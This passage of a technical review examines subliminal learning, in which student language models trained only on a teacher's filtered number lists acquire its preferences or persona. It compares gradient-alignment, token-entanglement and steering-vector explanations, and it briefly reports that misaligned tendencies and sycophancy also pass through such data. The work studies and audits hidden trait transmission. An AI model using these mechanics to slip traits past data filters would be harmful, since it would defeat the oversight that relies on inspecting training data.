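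- Transfer depends on the training settings and on the context. With the same 25,800 lists, Feng and colleagues' students named the cat 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter and 3% with full fine-tuning. The prompt at test time matters too. One group of Nief and colleagues' students named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% with an empty one.

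## First account: imitation from the same starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation in the same paper that reported the effect. They proved that if a teacher and a student start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. In the worst case, the step is perpendicular to that direction and brings the student no closer. The result holds for any training inputs. On this account, learning to imitate the owl teacher on number lists makes the student more like the teacher in general, including in its preference for owls.

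### The theorem

The teacher and student start with the same weights, written as one long list, θ₀. Training changes the teacher's weights to θ₀ + D, so D is the total change from training. The student's weights are still θ₀.

If D is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JD. J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each output on each training input and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that row's output changes with that column's weight.

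Suppose the student's loss is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. At θ₀ the gradient of this loss is −JᵀJD, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. A training step of size η therefore changes the student's weights by

η JᵀJD

J converts the teacher's weight change into a difference in outputs, and Jᵀ converts that difference back into a weight change for the student. The inner product with D shows whether the student moves towards the teacher:

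D · (η JᵀJD) = η ‖JD‖²

The training inputs determine J, but the squared length of JD cannot be negative for any inputs. It is zero only if JD is zero, which means that the teacher and student already agree on the training inputs, to a first approximation, and the student has nothing to imitate. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, derive the theorem in this form and stress that it is local, covering only the student's first step from the shared weights.

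The argument also works when the student matches probabilities instead of raw outputs. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, writes the step as η JᵀHJD, where H is a matrix computed from the output probabilities. For any list v of changes in the logits, v · Hv is the variance of those changes under the model's probabilities, so it can't be negative.

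The theorem also assumes that the teacher has taken only one small gradient step. D, the teacher's change in weights, then points in the direction in which the teacher's loss falls fastest, so a small student step with a positive inner product with D lowers that loss too. The student gets better at the teacher's task without training on it. The argument no longer holds once the teacher has trained for many steps, because D is then the sum of steps in different directions.

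The shared start matters for two reasons. First, J depends on the weights in a neural network, so JD is a good estimate of the difference in outputs only if the teacher's weights are close to the student's. Second, the difference between their weights is exactly what the teacher learned only if both began at the same point. If the student began from other random weights, that difference would also include the distance between two unrelated starting points, which is usually much larger than what the teacher learned.

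### A worked case

For example, suppose a model has two weights, which start at w = (0, 0), and its output for an input x is w · x. The teacher learns behaviour A, which is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and behaviour B, which is to output 2 for the input (0, 1). The teacher's loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 2)², which is 2.5 at the start. One gradient step of size 1 takes the teacher to (1, 2), where the loss is zero, so D = (1, 2).

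The student never trains on those two inputs. It takes one step of size 0.25 towards the teacher's output on another input, such as (1, 0.5), where the teacher's output is 2 and the student's is 0. J is the input here, so the step is 0.25 × 2 × (1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.25). The student's outputs for A and B are now 0.5 and 0.25, and both have moved towards the teacher's.

With the input (1, −0.25) the result is different:

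| Student's training input | Teacher's output | Student's weights after one step | Student's loss on A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.5) | 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | 1.66 |
| (1, −0.25) | 0.5 | (0.125, −0.031) | 2.45 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2.5 |

Trained on (1, −0.25), the student still approaches the teacher, and its total loss still falls. But its output for B is now slightly negative, when it should be 2. Longer training on the same input makes this worse, until the student matches the teacher perfectly on that input, at weights of about (0.47, −0.12). On (2, −1), the teacher's output is already the same as the student's, so the student doesn't move.

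The theorem therefore guarantees that the student moves closer to the teacher overall, but not that it acquires any particular trait. If B were the preference for owls and A some other difference between the models, training on (1, −0.25) would bring the student closer to the teacher overall but weaken its preference for owls.

### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues illustrated the theorem with the handwritten-digit experiment that Kitkana and Arora later repeated. In this experiment, the student is trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on noise images.

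The network has two hidden layers. The teacher's loss uses only the ten digit outputs, so the weights that lead directly to the extra outputs keep their random starting values. The extra outputs still change, because training changes the hidden layers they depend on.

The original student, like Kitkana and Arora's, classified more than half of the test digits correctly on average. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across Kitkana and Arora's 100 runs, which differed only in their random seeds.

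Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran controls on a network with a single hidden layer. Their student reached 75.2% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights but only 9.5% with different ones, compared with 8.4% for an untrained student. When the researchers froze the output head and trained only the layers below it, accuracy was still 73.1%. When they froze those layers instead, accuracy stayed at 8.4% because nothing that affects the digit outputs could change.

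The student's digit outputs work without any training because their weights are still nearly the same as the teacher's. Once the student's hidden layers represent an image roughly as the teacher's do, the digit outputs can use that representation. An experiment in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) supports this. Giving the student's whole output head new random weights before training lowered accuracy from 64% to 9%, while replacing only the weights for the three extra outputs lowered it to 38%.

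Blank and colleagues trained only the biases of such a network, which are numbers added to its activations regardless of the input, and accuracy stayed near 10%. They concluded that steering vectors, their explanation for the owl results, don't explain the digit classifiers. The two effects may have different mechanisms, so the digit results can't establish what happens in language models.

### From one small step to many large ones

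Real students take thousands of steps. After the first one, the student is no longer at θ₀ and J has changed, so the theorem doesn't rule out later steps undoing the progress.

In the digit classifiers, Kitkana and Arora found a weak gradient alignment that persisted through training, and the trait depended on it. The alignment was strongest early in training, when the student's loss on digits fell fastest. We would expect this pattern if the mechanism in the theorem continues through training and weakens as the student moves away from its starting weights.

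Li and colleagues try to explain this persistence by following the digit outputs directly instead of the distance between weights. They use a kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Suppose the teacher took one step on a single digit image, and the student takes one step on a single noise image. The student's logits for that digit image then change by approximately

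−η η_T MMᵀg

Here η and η_T are the step sizes of the student and the teacher, and g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the digit logits. M describes how strongly a change in the extra outputs on the noise image affects the digit outputs on the digit image. For any vector v, the inner product of v and MMᵀv is the squared length of Mᵀv, which can't be negative. The student's logits therefore can't move against the direction in which the teacher's training pushed them.

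This conclusion is stronger than the theorem's because it concerns the trait itself, but it requires a teacher that learned from one example. In the two-weight model, if the teacher had learned only behaviour B, one step on (1, −0.25) would have moved the student's output for B by +0.031. The teacher's learning A as well contributes −0.0625, so the output moves by −0.031 in total, which is the wrong direction.

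Li and colleagues assume that such contributions from other examples, along with the changes in J, are noise that averages out over many steps. This assumption fails in the two-weight model, where the interference from A has the same sign at every step, but it seems reasonable for their digit classifier. The change in the student's logits had a noisy but consistently positive component along the direction that improves digit classification, while for a student with different starting weights this component stayed near zero.

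The kernel account also makes predictions beyond the theorem. With few extra outputs, M can pass on only a few directions of change. Accuracy did rise steeply as Li and colleagues added extra outputs, then levelled off between five and ten, and never exceeded about 83%. The account also predicts that varied inputs will transfer more, because they affect more of the network. Random noise transferred more than real digit images did, and a constant image performed much worse than noise.

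If the mechanism depends on closeness to the starting weights, it should fail when the teacher moves too far. Chauhan and Shah tested this by changing the teacher's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
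| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

The last teacher classifies digits better than the one in the second row, but its student learns nothing. On real digits, the last teacher's three extra outputs carried an estimated 1.79 bits about which digit was shown, compared with 1.84 bits for a teacher whose student did well, so a lack of information in those outputs doesn't explain the student's failure. Similarly, Zhang and Chen found that as they raised the teacher's learning rate, the student first improved along with its teacher and then got worse.

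The theorem predicts the right direction, but transfer also occurs after changes that are not small. At a learning rate of 0.0001, where transfer was strongest, the teacher's first layer had already changed by 41% of its original size. The theorem doesn't give the point at which transfer fails, and Chauhan and Shah expect it to differ between architectures. The failure may have more than one cause, since a teacher that moves far also changes its digit outputs, which then no longer match the student's untrained ones.

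### How much of the trait the outputs expose

Zhang and Chen built an experiment in which a student's overall movement toward its teacher and the transfer of the trait can occur separately. They trained a network to classify both digits and pictures of clothing. They made the teacher by further training a copy of this network with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the original network and learned, on digit images, to match only the teacher's digit outputs. They measured how often the student confused trousers with sandals.

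A network with four hidden units picked up 41% of the teacher's error rate, though the standard error was large, at 16 points. Wider networks picked up less, and two small convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, picked up essentially none. The theorem applies to all of these networks. In a simulated quantum network, the student's error rate was 95% of the teacher's.

To explain the differences, Zhang and Chen compute the part of D that a student could reconstruct from the outputs it trains on, which is the smallest weight change that reproduces JD. They then calculate what share of the trait in D this part contains. In the two-weight model, from the input (1, 0.5), the student can reconstruct (1.6, 0.8), which contains 0.8/2 = 40% of behaviour B. From (1, −0.25), it can reconstruct only (0.47, −0.12), and the share is −0.12/2 = −6%.

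For the clothing experiment, this share was 0.45 in the narrow network and 0.95 in the quantum one, close to the observed transfer. The estimate needs a lot of data, and the narrow network's share fell to 0.11 when it was calculated with 16 digit images instead of 5,000. In the version with noise images and extra outputs, the share was 0.93, which helps explain why digit skills transfer so readily there.

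Madl uses a simpler measure, the cosine between the student's first step and D, which can be computed before the student trains. In the two-weight model, it is 0.80 for the input (1, 0.5) and 0.22 for (1, −0.25). Across 54 kinds of noise image in the digit experiment, ranking by cosine gave almost the same order as ranking by the student's final accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.95). Neither the length of the first step nor how well the student matched the extra outputs by the end predicted accuracy.

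Madl also made predictions for five new kinds of noise before training any student on them. Madl expected one kind, which contained only fine detail, to transfer little because digits are smooth shapes. But the cosine gave a predicted accuracy of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the cosine accurately predicted a result that the researcher did not expect.

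Other researchers have tried to explain transfer by looking at the networks' activations. Chauhan and Shah compared teachers and students with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same images. They moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in 16 stages, and student accuracy fell as CKA fell, with a correlation of 0.98. About half of the effect was gone at a CKA of 0.85, but in their experiment with learning rates, the student had already fallen to chance at 0.89. Overall similarity therefore can't determine transfer, even in this one network.

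*Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues, 2025) proposes that only similarity in the directions that represent the trait matters. The researchers trained a tiny language model, the teacher, on artificial sentences with two yes-or-no labels. The public label was whether two tokens matched, and the private one was a pseudorandom function of the tokens. Students learned to match only the teacher's public output. The researchers then tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could recover the private label from each student's activations.

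| Student | Overall CKA | CKA in the trait direction | Probe's accuracy above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's weights | 0.98 | 0.63 | 24 points |
| New random weights, first seed | 0.85 | 0.24 | 12 points |
| New random weights, second seed | 0.92 | 0.21 | 13 points |
| New random weights, different sentences | 0.97 | 0.25 | 20 points |

The first three rows fit the proposal, but the last one doesn't. The comparison is also flawed because the student in the first row started from the teacher's weights after training, so it already represented the private label before distillation. The same probe beat chance by 22 points on the teacher itself, so the student may just have kept the teacher's representation. The idea of a trait-specific direction agrees well with Zhang and Chen's results, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

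### From digit classifiers to the owl teacher

The students in the digit experiments train on soft labels or on the outputs themselves, while the owl student trains on sampled tokens. For one sampled token, the gradient with respect to the logits is the student's probabilities minus a list with 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Averaged over many samples from the teacher, that list becomes the teacher's probabilities, and the gradient is the same as for soft labels. Sampling therefore adds noise but doesn't change the average gradient, apart from the effect of whatever the filter removes.

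The noise could still be larger than the signal. For many steps of training on sampled text, Liu and colleagues write the student's total shift towards the trait as S + N, where S adds up the contributions from the evidence in each list and N adds up everything else. They prove that if S is larger than the absolute value of N, the student ends up closer to the trait, even if J changes along the way and most individual steps are noisy. But the proof does little more than add up terms, and it doesn't show that S will be that large in any given run.

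A more basic problem is that the theorem doesn't apply as it stands to the standard owl teacher, which differs from the student only in its prompt, so D is zero. It does apply to the teachers that Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned to have a preference, if the fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly.

The theorem can't explain why the owl student ends up with the preference and not with some other change that fits the numbers equally well. If a weight change D′ had the same effect on the number lists as the prompt, the student's first step would be η JᵀJD′, which has a non-negative inner product with D′. But many weight changes have that same effect, and some have nothing to do with owls. In the two-weight model, teachers at (1, 2) and (2, 0) both output 2 for the input (1, 0.5). A student that trains on this input approaches both, although the teacher at (2, 0) doesn't have behaviour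 B. Blank and colleagues' explanation for the owl preference is that the student learns a steering vector that imitates the prompt.

Li and colleagues tested one prediction of their kernel account in a language model. Qwen students of a cat-loving teacher named the cat about 91% of the time after training on its number lists, 63% after training on its replies to gibberish and 34% after training on its answers to medical questions. The researchers attribute this order to random inputs affecting more of the network, as noise images do. The order could also arise because medical questions leave the teacher less freedom in what to write, so the prompt influences its words less.

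The theorem still requires identical starting weights. It shows that a shared start is enough for the student to approach the teacher, but people often misread it as showing that a shared start is also necessary. Tang and colleagues found transfer between language models with different starting weights, and Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found it between digit classifiers with mismatched hidden layers. The theorem is consistent with these results but can't explain them.

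The theorem also can't explain the size of the effect in language models. It applies whether the student trains all its weights or only an adapter, so it doesn't explain why Feng and colleagues found strong transfer with a rank-1 adapter and hardly any with full fine-tuning. Madl's cosine was a good predictor for digits but not a reliable one in pretrained language models, where preferences for single words also passed between models with different starting weights. The theorem guarantees that ‖JD‖², a sum over every output at every position in the training text, isn't negative, but it doesn't show which tokens contribute most to that sum.

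## Second account: a few tokens carry the signal

The theorem about starting weights applies equally to every token in the number lists. Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed instead in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that particular numbers carry the preference. In their example, a model that becomes more likely to write "owl" also becomes slightly more likely to write 087, and training a model to write 087 makes it more likely to write "owl". They call this token entanglement.

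Their hypothesis has three steps:

1. The owl prompt raises the teacher's probability of writing "owl", even in the middle of a number list.
2. The probabilities of the numbers entangled with "owl" rise too, so these numbers appear more often in the lists.
3. The student learns to give those numbers a higher probability, and its probability of writing "owl" rises with them.

### How the output head can couple two tokens

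Before a model writes a token, its last layer receives a list of activations, h. The output head has one row of weights, wᵢ, for each token, and the token's logit is wᵢ · h. Qwen2.5-7B has about 152,000 tokens, but its h has only 3,584 entries, so the rows can't all be perpendicular. If the rows for "owl" and 087 point partly in the same direction, adding a small multiple ε of the "owl" row to h raises the logit of 087 by ε(w₀₈₇ · w_owl). Adding ε times the 087 row raises the logit of "owl" by the same amount. The hypothesis uses the first effect to explain the teacher and the second to explain the student.

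A model with four tokens and two activations shows the whole process:

| Token | Row in the output head | Logit without the owl prompt, h = (0, 3) | Logit with it, h = (0.5, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| owl | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| cat | (−1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 087 | (0.3, 1) | 3 | 3.15 |
| 412 | (−0.3, 1) | 3 | 2.85 |

The teacher writes a number about 95% of the time, and the filter discards everything else. In the remaining data, 57% of the numbers are 087 and 43% are 412. The student starts at h = (0, 3), where the two numbers are equally likely. Their logits differ by 0.6 times the first entry of h, so the student can match the data only by raising that entry to 0.5. "Owl" is then 2.7 times as likely as "cat", although neither word was in the data.

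The example works so well because it leaves the student no other way to favour 087 over 412. A real model can change in thousands of directions, and most of them barely affect "owl". The shortage of dimensions also forces only a little overlap between rows. Two random rows with 3,584 entries typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.017, so any strong coupling would have to come from the way pretraining arranged the rows. Qwen2.5 also splits numbers into single digits, so 087 has no row of its own in that model.

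### Tests with single numbers

To find an animal's entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the animal, asked for its favourite animal and checked which numbers it was most likely to answer with. For owls, the most likely answer was still "owl", but 087 was more likely than other numbers.

They then reversed the test, without any training. When the system prompt told the model to love the number 087, "owl", which had a probability of about 1%, became one of the five most likely answers. The prompt "You love the number 23" raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Prompting with numbers worked for 12 of 18 animals, while by their count subliminal learning had worked for 7 of the 18 in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions.

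They also checked the number lists from the original study. For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's lists than in the lists for other animals, often by enough to identify the animal. The method failed for some animals, such as elephants, for which subliminal learning had also shown limited success.

These tests show that a model can associate a number with an animal and that the association leaves a trace in the teacher's data, but not that the association is in the output head. In the prompting test, 087 is in the model's input and "owl" is in its later output, so the effect could arise anywhere in the network. Comparing the output head's rows for "owl" and its numbers would be more direct, but none of the tests does this. Both methods may also work for the same animals just because it is easy to get Qwen to name them.

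Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so a teacher that can't write unlikely tokens should pass on less of the trait. Zur and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 nano. When they blocked every token with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. They conclude that unlikely tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

### Positions where teachers disagree

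In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues tested the hypothesis by removing the entangled numbers from the data, and the preference still passed to the student. It also passed when the teacher used greedy decoding, always writing its most probable token, so the data couldn't reveal the teacher's probabilities through occasional unlikely tokens.

A trait can still affect a model's greedy output where its two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. Suppose the next digit is 7 with a probability of 40% and 1 with a probability of 39%. A small shift in these probabilities from the cat prompt can change which digit the teacher writes, whereas the same shift would not change the digit if 7 had a probability of 99%.

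Schrodi and colleagues find such positions with counterfactual teachers, which are copies of the model with other preferences. At each position in a cat teacher's list, they give these other teachers the same request and preceding tokens, and check which token each would write next. If the results differ, the token at that position is a divergence token. About 5–18% of positions qualify. The counterfactual teachers supply no training data.

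Schrodi and colleagues then trained students on the lists but computed the loss on only some of the tokens. The preference typically still passed to the student when the loss included only the divergence tokens, but there was little or no transfer when it included only the other tokens. Divergence tokens also influenced the transfer of misaligned tendencies.

Little of the trait passes through the other positions, as one would expect, because the teachers would all have written the same tokens there. Those tokens hardly distinguish a cat teacher from an owl teacher. The result for the divergence tokens is more informative, because it shows that the student can learn the trait without direct training on more than four-fifths of the data.

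The signal would concentrate in this way even if the prompt nudged every position equally. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the trait changes the difference between their logits by a small amount δ. The average evidence for the trait at that position is then about

½ p(1 − p) δ² nats

This is 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. A divergence token therefore need not have any special connection to cats. It may be a place where no token was close to certain, so a general shift in the model's probabilities had a visible effect.

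The results rule out the simplest version of entanglement, in which a fixed set of numbers carries the preference wherever they appear, but not a coupling that depends on the preceding text. They are also in tension with the GPT-4.1 nano experiment, where blocking unlikely tokens halved the effect. Schrodi and colleagues show that transfer doesn't need the leaked probabilities, but these could still strengthen it in some models.

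### Entanglement in an artificial channel

Madl tested the output head in a setting designed to isolate it. A teacher learned to favour one token, such as "seven" or "owl". The student then trained to match the teacher's probabilities on random tokens, but Madl removed the favoured token from the loss, so only the probabilities of other tokens could carry the preference. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability of writing the favoured token on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

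The tokens whose probabilities rose most alongside the favoured token's tended to have rows similar to its own in the output head. For "seven", these were "eight", "nine" and "six", and for "owl" they included "eagle" and other forms of "owl". Madl edited the favoured token's row to remove the directions it shared with its closest neighbours, and the token's probability fell below 0.001. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect, and the edited model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

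This edit also shortens the row, which could weaken the token for reasons unrelated to entanglement. Madl therefore ran another test that leaves the row alone and drops the neighbours from the loss instead:

| Neighbours dropped from the loss | Probability of the favoured token |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Dropping equally common random tokens left the probability at 0.49. Madl also created a preference without a teacher, by training a student to give the neighbours an extra 0.4 of total probability. This raised the favoured token's probability to 0.13, while doing the same with random tokens had almost no effect.

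This is strong evidence that coupling in the output head can carry a preference for a token. But the neighbours are mostly related words, and a link between "owl" and "eagle" is much less puzzling than one between "owl" and 087. Madl also tried a version closer to the standard experiment, in which the teacher had a favourite digit and the student trained on the teacher's number lists with that digit removed from the loss. The digit's probability on neutral prompts reached 0.017, about 110 times its starting value, and editing its row brought it back to zero. But the preferred token is itself a number, and 36 of its 40 closest neighbours are other numbers, so this experiment doesn't test whether number lists can carry a preference for an animal. Madl doesn't claim that entanglement is the main mechanism for preferences, where divergence tokens may carry most of the signal.

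A few tokens don't seem to carry every trait. Madl also trained a sycophantic teacher, one that agrees with users' false claims. Students still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect when words of agreement and correction were removed from the loss. Removing their neighbours too lowered this only to 59%.

### Which numbers, or in what order?

Shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, although their order shouldn't matter if certain numbers carry the preference. In those tests the researchers moved numbers between replies, which also broke their connection to the requests.

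Tang and colleagues (October 2026) drew synthetic lists at random from the frequencies of a teacher's first numbers. These lists lack the same connections, but in Pythia-160M they kept 40–92% of the transfer across four animals and three versions of the model. For dogs in the original version, students gave "dog" a probability of 0.730 after training on the teacher's own lists, 0.459 after the synthetic lists and 0.011 after lists from the plain model. The synthetic lists kept 62% of the gain over the plain model.

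Tang and colleagues also reassigned the frequencies at random among numbers with the same number of digits. This kept the lists just as uneven but changed which numbers were common. In five of six comparisons, transfer fell almost to the level of the control. So transfer depends on which numbers are common, as Zur and colleagues' hypothesis predicts.

But these teachers' own lists had very little order to destroy. To give the teachers their preference, the researchers had trained them to name an animal and stop, which probably also taught them to stop early when writing numbers. The teachers in the main comparison wrote only 1.0–1.2 numbers per reply on average. The synthetic lists had about ten, so they gave the student more draws from the teacher's frequencies than the real lists did. Further tests with dogs in the finished Pythia-160M show how much this matters:

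| Numbers in a teacher's reply | Numbers in a synthetic reply | Transfer kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | About 10 | 62% |
| About 1 | 1 | 29% |
| 1.5 to 5 | About 10 | 11% |

When the teachers wrote longer replies, Pythia's results look much more like those of the models in the shuffling experiments. List length therefore explains part of the difference between 40–92% and the near-total loss elsewhere.

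Length can't be the whole explanation. Teachers made from two earlier snapshots of the same model wrote longer replies and kept 47% and 54%, compared with 11% for the finished model. In OLMo-1B, where the strongest teachers also wrote mostly one number per reply, synthetic lists for the elephant preference kept only 5–36%. A single number has no internal order, so much of the signal in OLMo probably lies in how that number depends on the request.

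The request matters in Pythia too. Each request contained 10 to 20 random example numbers. When Tang and colleagues deleted these from the student's training data but left the teacher's replies unchanged, transfer fell by about half. The example numbers carry no preference themselves, since the control data contained the same ones. But the student learns more from a reply when it is also given the example numbers that the teacher was given.

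### Random numbers without a teacher

In their experiment without a teacher (November 2026), Long and Paulo paired about 20,000 requests to continue a list with replies made of random numbers from 0 to 999. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on all of this data, then used the resulting student to score every number in the replies. The score predicts whether training on that number would make the model more or less likely to answer "elephant" rather than one of 16 other animals. It is an inner product of gradients, like the one Liu and colleagues computed for whole lists.

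They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists, but excluded from the loss the 27% of numbers with the most anti-elephant scores. This copy named the elephant 80% of the time, compared with 17% for the untrained model. Excluding the most pro-elephant numbers instead brought the rate close to zero, and excluding a random 27% made little difference. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54%, but the rates for snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only about 6–8%.

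A number left out of the loss is still in the student's input, but the student isn't trained to produce it. The numbers it is trained to produce are no longer a uniform sample, because they are skewed towards those associated with the elephant. In this experiment, the selection introduces the bias that the teacher's preference introduces in the standard one.

Long and Paulo also checked whether a few numbers were responsible. They divided the ranking into tenths and left out one tenth at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they left out the most pro-elephant tenth to 50% when they left out the most anti-elephant tenth, passing the rate for random omissions near the middle. This suggests that a large share of the numbers have some effect on the answer in this model. The results on divergence tokens are compatible with this because they concern which tokens a teacher's prompt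 affects, and those may include only a few of the numbers that can influence the student.

The connections also change during training. When Long and Paulo computed the scores in the original model instead of the trained student, leaving out anti-elephant numbers raised the rate only to about 25–28%. They say they are unsure why the method works. The scores already include each number's effect on the elephant answer, so they measure the connection between numbers and animals but don't explain it.

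### From a number to an animal

These experiments show where part of the signal is. In Schrodi and colleagues' models, a minority of positions is enough to pass on the trait. How much the frequencies of individual numbers matter depends on the model and its stage of pretraining. But a full list of the numbers and positions that matter would not explain why learning them changes a model's answer about animals.

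The four-token model does not show this problem because it has only one h. A real model computes a new h at every position, from all the text so far. The same weights produce the h for the fourth number in a list and the h for a favourite animal, but from different inputs. A student could therefore learn to favour 087 in number lists without changing its activations when someone asks about animals. That student would not prefer owls, even though the rows of its output head would be just as entangled.

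Two findings suggest that the important change happens before the output head. Schrodi and colleagues found that training a single early layer is enough for transfer. In Madl's artificial channel, transfer was just as strong when the output head was frozen. Madl also found that a single direction of change in the activations accounted for about 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's logit rose. In that case, the layers below the output head shift the activations, and entanglement describes how the head turns that shift into probabilities.

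It is also unclear how much the student acquires a preference and how much the word just becomes more likely everywhere. In one of Madl's tests, students with a favoured brand name produced it in response to every neutral prompt. In Tang and colleagues' students, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by 0.29–0.47 on questions about preferences but by only 0.018, on average, on prompts such as "The capital of France is". This looks like a real preference, but it could also come from an equal rise in the animal's logit on every prompt, because the same rise adds less probability where the animal was an extremely unlikely answer to begin with.

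## Third account: the student learns a steering vector

A student could fit its teacher's number lists by adding one fixed vector to its activations. If it added that vector whatever the text was about, its answers about animals would change too. Blank and colleagues argue that this is mostly what happens. They propose that the prompt "You love cats" affects the teacher roughly as a steering vector would, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student nearly the same vector.

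A learned steering vector would explain how fitting the numbers changes the student's answers about animals, which both earlier accounts leave unexplained. Blank and colleagues also point out that a student of a cat-loving teacher never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. It might do so if the word had simply become more likely everywhere.

### Two vectors

Both vectors are average differences between activations at some layer. Let h(s, x) be the base model's activations when it reads the system prompt s and the number request x, and let h′(s, x) be the trained student's. Then

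v_teacher = average over x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average over x of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

The teacher vector captures the effect of the trait prompt on an untrained model. The student vector captures the effect of training, and is computed from two runs that don't mention cats. To compare the vectors, Blank and colleagues measure both at the marker that opens the model's reply, where the model has read the whole request but has not yet written a number.

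The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For control students, which trained on numbers from a neutral prompt, it stayed at about 0.1. A high cosine could still reflect something all the trait prompts share, such as the instruction to let a passion colour every answer, so the researchers also subtracted the average vector across traits. Teacher and student vectors for the same trait remained similar, while those for different traits typically had a cosine near zero.

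Students also picked up traits other than favourite animals. One teacher had a preference for haiku, and its student, trained only on numbers, answered "Tell me about a river" with a three-line poem. The student of a teacher with a pirate persona introduced itself as Captain Jack.

### Adding and removing the vectors

Cosine similarity can't show that the vectors cause anything, so Blank and colleagues tested adding and removing each one. For the teacher vector, they did this while the teacher wrote its lists, then trained a new student on those lists. For the student vector, they did it after training, while the student answered questions. They later repeated all four tests with a teacher that had learned to love cats through fine-tuning on 400 questions and answers.

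| Test | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the lists with the base model plus the teacher vector | The trait passes | Half of the preference passes |
| Remove the teacher vector from the teacher | Almost nothing passes | Nothing passes |
| Add the student vector to the base model | The trait appears | 58% of the preference appears |
| Remove the student vector from the student | Over half of the trait behaviour disappears | Over 80% disappears |

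The percentages for the fine-tuned teacher are shares of a small effect, because its ordinary student named the cat only 19.2% of the time. The results were similar when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text, and when the adapters had rank 8, 16 or 64.

The two removal tests are the most informative because they start from an ordinary teacher and student. The test that adds the teacher vector uses a steered teacher instead, so it shows what a student can learn from a vector but not what it normally learns from a prompt.

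The phrase "a single vector" also understates the interventions. For Qwen, the researchers took the student vector from layer 10 but added or removed it at every layer. The tests therefore show that one direction matters throughout the network, which is a weaker claim than saying that adding the vector at one layer produces the trait.

### How a vector with meaning leaves meaningless marks

A vector that makes a model talk about cats also changes many other things. Blank and colleagues distinguish its semantic effects, such as more mentions of cats, from side effects specific to the model, such as a slightly higher probability of some digit. The filter removes the semantic effects from the data but leaves ordinary digits in.

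Suppose a model has two activations, and a steering vector (a, b) raises the logit of "cat" on animal questions by a. At one position in a number list, the vector changes the logit of 7 relative to 1 by 0.2a + b. At another position, the change is −0.3a + b. The cat teacher's vector is (1, 1), so the shifts in its lists are 1.2 and 0.7.

A student trained on only the first position could match it by adding (0, 1.2), which has no effect on the probability of "cat". But if the student has to add the same vector at every position, only (1, 1) fits both, and that vector makes "cat" more likely. The digits are therefore enough to determine the whole vector, including the part that affects "cat".

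A different model might have the same cat direction but different side effects, say −0.2a + b at the first position and 0.3a + b at the second. The only vector that fits the same lists is then (−1, 1), which makes "cat" less likely. A student can therefore recover the teacher's preference from the lists only if it has the same side effects as the teacher.

The general argument resembles the theorem about starting weights. Suppose the student can change only by adding a vector u, which starts at zero, and the teacher's vector v is small. The student's average loss then exceeds its lowest possible value by about

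½ (v − u) · F(v − u)

where F is a matrix that measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the activations. The first training step is ηFv. Its inner product with v is η v · Fv, which can't be negative. For a prompted teacher, the weight difference D in the theorem was zero, but v is not.

Real students train weights, so they could learn a different shift for every kind of text, and the algebra doesn't rule that out. But Blank and colleagues found that the gradient from a cat teacher's numbers, compared with the gradient from neutral numbers, has a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. In their experiments, this component accumulated only with certain optimisers.

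They also tested whether the vectors are model-specific. They took vectors for ten animals and emotions from Qwen and from OLMo, steered each model with its own vectors, and measured how well it predicted text from the corresponding teachers. A model's vectors reliably helped it predict number lists from its own teachers. But OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists, which fits the finding that preferences don't pass between the two models. With two versions of OLMo, one tuned for chat and one for long reasoning, each version's vectors helped it predict the other's text, though they helped less with numbers than with ordinary text.

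### Vectors without meaning

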